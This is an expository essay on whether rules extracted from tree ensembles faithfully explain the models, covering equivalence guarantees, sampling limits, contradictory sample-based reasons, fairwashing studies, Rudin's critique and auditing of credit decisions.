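PINE's probability guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose a lender uses α = 0.05 and then opens a branch in a city where 30% of applicants score above the threshold. The two ensembles still agree on the other 70%, because the solver's proof doesn't depend on who applies. But PINE no longer guarantees agreement on 95% of applicants.

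The lender can detect this change by tracking how many new applicants' scores exceed the threshold. It can also keep the original ensemble and use it for those applicants, which restores full agreement but requires storing both models. To get a valid threshold for the new population, it would have to recalibrate on recent applicants. The solver would then have to search the new region if it is larger than the old one.

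A solver timeout is a more serious problem because it undermines the guarantee inside the region too. If the solver stops early without finding a counterexample, there may still be one. In the main experiments, every search finished within its 120-second limit, so those results are certified.

Deeper trees make the searches much longer. The next table gives averages over the 12 datasets for 30 trees and α = 0.8.

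| Tree depth | Trees removed | Seconds | Datasets with at most 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9% | 3.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.1% | 21.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 180.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 932.8 | 6 |

At depth 5, PINE took more than 15 minutes on average and removed almost nothing on half of the datasets. More trees also slow it down. At depth 3, the average time rose from 1.9 seconds with 10 trees to 755 seconds with 50. Yajima and Matsui advise users to report whether the solver finished, since a pruned ensemble looks the same either way.

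## What each kind of rule set can truthfully explain

People can read a rule such as "income at most 30: refuse" in three ways:

- The model refused this applicant, whose income is 20.
- The model would refuse anyone with an income of at most 30.
- People with an income of at most 30 tend not to repay their loans.

Prediction equivalence guarantees only the statement about this applicant, and only if the applicant was in the training data. Logical equivalence also guarantees the statement about anyone with such an income. Neither guarantees the statement about repayment, because both requirements compare the rules with the model, not with what borrowers did.

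An explanation usually needs more than a match on one case. Telling an applicant "we refused you because your income is at most 30" implies that such an income is enough for a refusal, whatever the applicant's debt or job. This claim also covers other people, including some who may never apply. If the model refused only applications 17, 42 and 95, a rule that refuses those three numbers is prediction equivalent to the model, but nobody would accept it as the reason for the refusals.

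### Different reasons for the same answers

In the three-tree vote, the rules "if A then yes" and "if B then yes" each fit every record. If A means "has a mortgage" and B means "is married", the lender could tell an approved applicant that the mortgage was decisive or that the marriage was.

Exact rule sets for the same model can also differ, like the two shortest sets for "the answers are not all the same". But every stand-alone rule in an exact set is true of the model, so the choice of set affects only which true reasons the reader sees.

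An exact rule set must also mention every feature that can change the model's answer. If changing C alone changes the answer on some input, rules that never mention C give the same answer before and after the change, so they are wrong in at least one of the two cases. If a feature never affects the model's answer, we can delete every condition on it and the rules stay sound. After these deletions, all exact rule sets mention the same features.

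In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) prove a similar result for feature values. Minimal reasons that hold over the whole feature space mention exactly the values that can make a difference to the prediction. Reasons drawn from a sample can include values that make no difference and miss some that do, as "If A then yes" misses both B and C.

### The argument for dropping unsupported rules

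Yan and colleagues defend ECoTE's deletions by arguing that a dataset of N examples can support at most N distinctions, so a list of more than N rules must contain some that no example supports. Those rules cover situations that don't arise in the data, or their predictions are unvalidated and "hence not trustworthy". If the ensemble predicts well, its good predictions probably come from the other rules, so deleting the unsupported ones should do little harm.

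No training example reaches these rules, but each rule adds up scores from leaves that were individually fitted to training examples, so the sum can still be a good prediction for a new input. ECoTE's deletions made the boosted Course-TA model noticeably worse on new data, so some of the deleted rules must have been useful there, although on most relations the results hardly changed. Support from training examples can also be weak evidence that a rule predicts well, because ECoTE keeps a rule that covers only one example, and the ensemble was fitted to that example.

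A rule can describe a model accurately and still be an untrustworthy guide to the world. For example, the exact rule for a new professor without publications is completely reliable as a statement of the score that the ensemble gives such a professor, but it may be a poor guide to who advises whom.

The bigger problem is that when ECoTE drops a rule or a condition, another rule takes over the affected inputs, because a decision list answers every input. No training example supports that rule's score on those inputs either. The new professor gets w2 + w9 instead of w2 + w10, and the reader can no longer see what the ensemble would have done. If the worry is lack of evidence, it would be better to keep the exact rule and print beside it the number of training examples it covers. Another option is to give no answer, as sound rules do for inputs they don't cover.

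People who want a general picture of the model have good reason to prefer ECoTE, because a list too long to read explains nothing to them, and some of SCoTE's lists have thousands of rules. Many of those rules may describe cases that can't exist, and others may concern cases so rare that no user will ever ask about them. These reasons don't apply to someone with a question about an unusual case, and a long exact list is still useful to a program, which can look up the rule for one input or find every rule that mentions a given feature.

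Yan and colleagues object that the relabelled tree is neither logically equivalent to the ensemble nor equivalent on the examples, and so "cannot be directly used for interpretation of the original model." By their own standard, ECoTE's list can be used to interpret the ensemble's scores on the training examples, but nothing has been established about other inputs.

### What agreement on a sample proves

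Fresh inputs can show how often the rules and the model disagree in practice. Suppose they disagree on a share p of the inputs from some source. The chance that 1,000 random inputs from that source show no disagreement is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the model and the rules agree on all 1,000 fresh inputs in a test, we can be 95% confident that their disagreement rate is at most about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs. The test needs no labels, because it only compares the model's answers with the rules' answers on the same inputs.

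A disagreement rate of 0.3% still allows 3,000 different decisions among a million applicants. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, all the disagreements could fall within it and affect 30% of its members. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten people from that group. Even if the rules and the model agreed on all ten, the group's disagreement rate could still be as high as 26%.

The training set can't serve as the sample. The extraction algorithm looked for rules that match the model there, so the test would find no disagreements whatever the rate on other inputs. Even a list that repeats the training examples one by one would pass. A separate test set has the same problem if people use it to choose between rule sets. If someone extracts 100 rule sets that each disagree with the model on 0.3% of inputs, and tests them all on the same 1,000 inputs, about five will show no disagreements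 by chance. Allowing for 100 attempts raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate from 0.3% to 0.76%.

The model may also behave differently on its training inputs than on new ones, so the sample should contain only inputs that were not used to train the model or extract the rules.

The limit also holds only for the population that the sample came from. If different kinds of people start applying, the limit and PINE's probability guarantee no longer hold, but a proof of logical equivalence still does.

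### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Some of the clearest measurements of this problem come from neural networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network finds the matching opening bracket by comparing lists of numbers that represent positions in the string.

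The researchers shortened these lists to as few as four numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation in 1,000 training strings as possible. The simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of test strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave a different answer.

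Friedman and colleagues suggest that the shortened lists preserve coarse features, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough to find the right bracket in simple strings but not in harder ones. A rule that tests only A works for a similar reason, as long as B always matches A.

Studying only a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. In another version, the network had to draw on a single earlier position instead of a weighted mixture of positions. This change used no data, and the simplified network closely matched the original on every test set except the one with more deeply nested strings. On that set, the original got about 75% right and the simplified network slightly more.

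The team then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one component at a time. Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, the original and simplified versions agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the team simplified a component that helps to copy names from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated names then fell to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar data doesn't always cause one.

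The networks were small and the simplifications were not if-then rules, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a rule list would fail. But the figures show that a simplification can match the original model almost perfectly on familiar data and still often disagree with it elsewhere, even on inputs that the original model handles well.

### Reasons that contradict each other

Reasons drawn from a sample can be false even when the source of the data doesn't change. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that such reasons can contradict each other, as in the platypus example, where they implied both that the animal was a mammal and that it was not.

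Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) prove in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* that no method can always avoid such contradictions and still give every input in the sample a minimal reason. For five datasets with few enough features to list the whole feature space, they also computed all minimal reasons from a random part of that space. With half of the space, between 0.04% and 3.5% of the reasons contradicted no other reason, depending on the dataset. With three quarters, between 3% and 16% did. Real training sets contain a far smaller share of the feature space.

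These percentages partly overstate the problem, because a contradiction shows only that one of the two reasons is false. Amgoud and colleagues also note that real inputs may be confined to a small part of the feature space, where fewer contradictions would matter. The percentages also understate the problem in part, because they leave out reasons that are consistent but wrong. For example, "if A then yes" and "if not A then no" never contradict each other, but they get the three-tree vote wrong on two of its eight inputs.

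Adding data to the sample removes false reasons but never adds true ones. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example of a model with two yes-or-no features that answers yes if exactly one of them is yes. If the sample contains only "no, no", which the model answers no, and "no, yes", which it answers yes, then the second feature being no seems enough for a no. Adding "yes, no", which the model answers yes, shows that it isn't enough.

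A reason that holds over the whole feature space also holds on any sample, so a program that lists every reason compatible with the sample will include all the true ones, but it can't use the sample to distinguish them from the false ones. The three researchers also attribute the conflict between consistency and complete coverage to the requirement that reasons be minimal. Giving all of an applicant's details as the reason, for instance, never leads to a contradiction, but it explains very little.

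### When the matching rule is the reason

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* shows when the conditions of the rule that matches an applicant can be taken as the reason for the decision. For rules that test for particular values, these conditions are an abductive explanation of the rule set's answer if no two rules with different predictions can apply to the same input and no condition is redundant. If the rule is also sound, its conditions explain the original model's answer too, although the model may not need all of them.

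Rule sets from widely used software often fail this test. In those learned with Orange, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input. The figure was 99% for Boomer, although its rules are meant to overlap because Boomer adds up their scores, much like a tree ensemble. The same study checked anchors for three datasets and four types of model, and found contradictory pairs in all 12 combinations, making up between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs with different predictions.

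The paths of a single decision tree can't overlap, but they often contain redundant conditions. Of 196 classification trees learned with scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, 175 had conditions that could be removed from a path because other paths with the same prediction already covered the extra inputs. The other 21 trees reached the time limit. On average, a third of the conditions were redundant. Software that searches for optimal trees produced less redundancy, with 10% of conditions redundant in 135 of its 177 trees.

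A redundant condition doesn't make a rule false, but it can mislead. For example, the two-tree lender's model does refuse anyone with an income of at most 30 and at most two years in the job. An applicant who reads this rule might wait until their third year and reapply, but the model would refuse them again because an income of at most 30 is enough for refusal. Removing redundant conditions avoids this problem, but the resulting rule can depend on the order in which they are removed.

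### Rules that hide a bias

The misleading rules so far have been accidents, but a company can also search for them on purpose. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They trained a random forest on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among the people whose predictions the company would have to explain, the rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women.

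Their program, LaundryML, searches for short rule lists that agree with the forest but show a smaller difference between the groups. It produced 50 lists for each of 12 settings. The team kept the lists whose difference was at most half the forest's and picked the one with the highest fidelity. That list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of the people and showed a difference of 5.8 points. Gender was the second most influential feature in the forest and the least influential in the list. The result for the rearrest data was less convincing, since halving the difference lowered fidelity to 74.8%.

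The program can also explain one rejection at a time. With a strong enough preference for fairness, it found a rule list for every rejected woman the team considered in the census data. Each list rejected her, as the forest did, and showed no difference between men and women among people similar to her. The list had to match the forest's answer only in her case. An explanation can therefore be correct about one decision and still misrepresent how the model makes decisions.

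Testing the explanation on new people may not expose the trick. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the experiment with more datasets and model types. With logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features instead of rules, they could always halve the unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% on census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on rearrests and 90% on credit-card defaults. Fidelity was about as high for people whose data had not been used to build the explanation.

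Complete prediction equivalence would prevent this. The difference between two groups depends only on who belongs to each group and what the predictions are, so rules that agree with the model on every person in a set produce the same difference in that set. If the rules and the model disagree on a share d of people, their group differences can differ by at most d divided by the smaller group's share of the set. For example, if they disagree on 0.3% of applicants and the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, the gap is at most 3 percentage points.

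The company could still choose which reason to give. If gender matched some harmless-looking feature in the records, a prediction-equivalent list could use that feature instead of gender. Logically equivalent rules must include gender if changing it alone ever changes the model's prediction.

But exact rules can also leave out gender because the model does not use it. The model might instead penalise part-time work, which is more common among women in many countries. The rules would then describe the model correctly, but nobody could tell from reading them that it rejects more women. Finding that out requires data on actual applicants.

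### Would a faithful explanation just be the model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects more generally in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that explanations of black boxes must be wrong in places, and that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead.

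Exact compression can produce rules that compute the same function as the model but that people can read, unlike the original trees. Four rules reproduce every decision of the two-tree lender, and SCoTE turned 20 trees for matching citations into seven rules with exactly the same scores. Rudin is right that the trees are then unnecessary, and the lender could use the rules instead, although the trees were still useful for finding them.

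Her objection is stronger when the exact list is long. The 890-leaf tree that reproduces a breast-cancer forest is faithful, but it is too long for a doctor to read as an explanation. A readable version has to give something up, but its rules can remain sound if they leave some inputs unanswered.

The cardiotocography results support Rudin's practical advice, because a short rule set learned directly from the labels was as accurate as the boosted trees. A hospital choosing a new model would have no reason to prefer the trees. But someone investigating decisions the trees have already made needs to know about the trees, and rules learned from the labels can't provide that information.

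### Auditing, contesting a decision and learning about the domain

Auditors often ask whether a model never does something, such as refuse someone because of their gender. Only exact rules or a solver's proof can confirm this for all possible applicants. A single pair of inputs that differ only in gender but get different decisions is enough to disprove it. Rules with no guarantee can suggest where to look for such a pair, as long as the auditor then runs the model itself. To compare refusal rates between groups of actual applicants, the auditor needs only the model's decisions.

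People who contest a decision usually want to know what would have changed it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions that show how a decision could change. The answer concerns an input that is probably not in the training data. Take an applicant to the three-tree lender for whom A, B and C are all no. According to the rule "if A then yes", getting a mortgage (A) would be enough for approval. But if the applicant gets one, the model still refuses, because it requires two of the three. A sound rule for the refusal, such as "no if neither A nor B", correctly explains the decision, but the applicant needs a sound "yes" rule to learn what would lead to approval.

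A true counterfactual can still be chosen to conceal something. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank that favours one demographic group tells a refused customer that they would have got the loan with twice the income. It doesn't mention that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group. Both statements may be true of the model, but only the second gives the customer grounds for a complaint. A full set of exact rules would let the customer's lawyer find the omitted statement.

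Someone who wants to learn about the domain, for instance which borrowers repay, doesn't need either kind of equivalence, because rules that copy the model faithfully also copy its mistakes. The rules only need to predict the actual outcomes of new cases well. Yan and colleagues' argument is most convincing for this purpose. A model's predictions for borrowers unlike any in the data are at best extrapolations, so leaving them out loses little knowledge about borrowers. But if mortgages and marriages always coincide in the records, neither the records nor any rule extracted from the model can show which of them matters for repayment.
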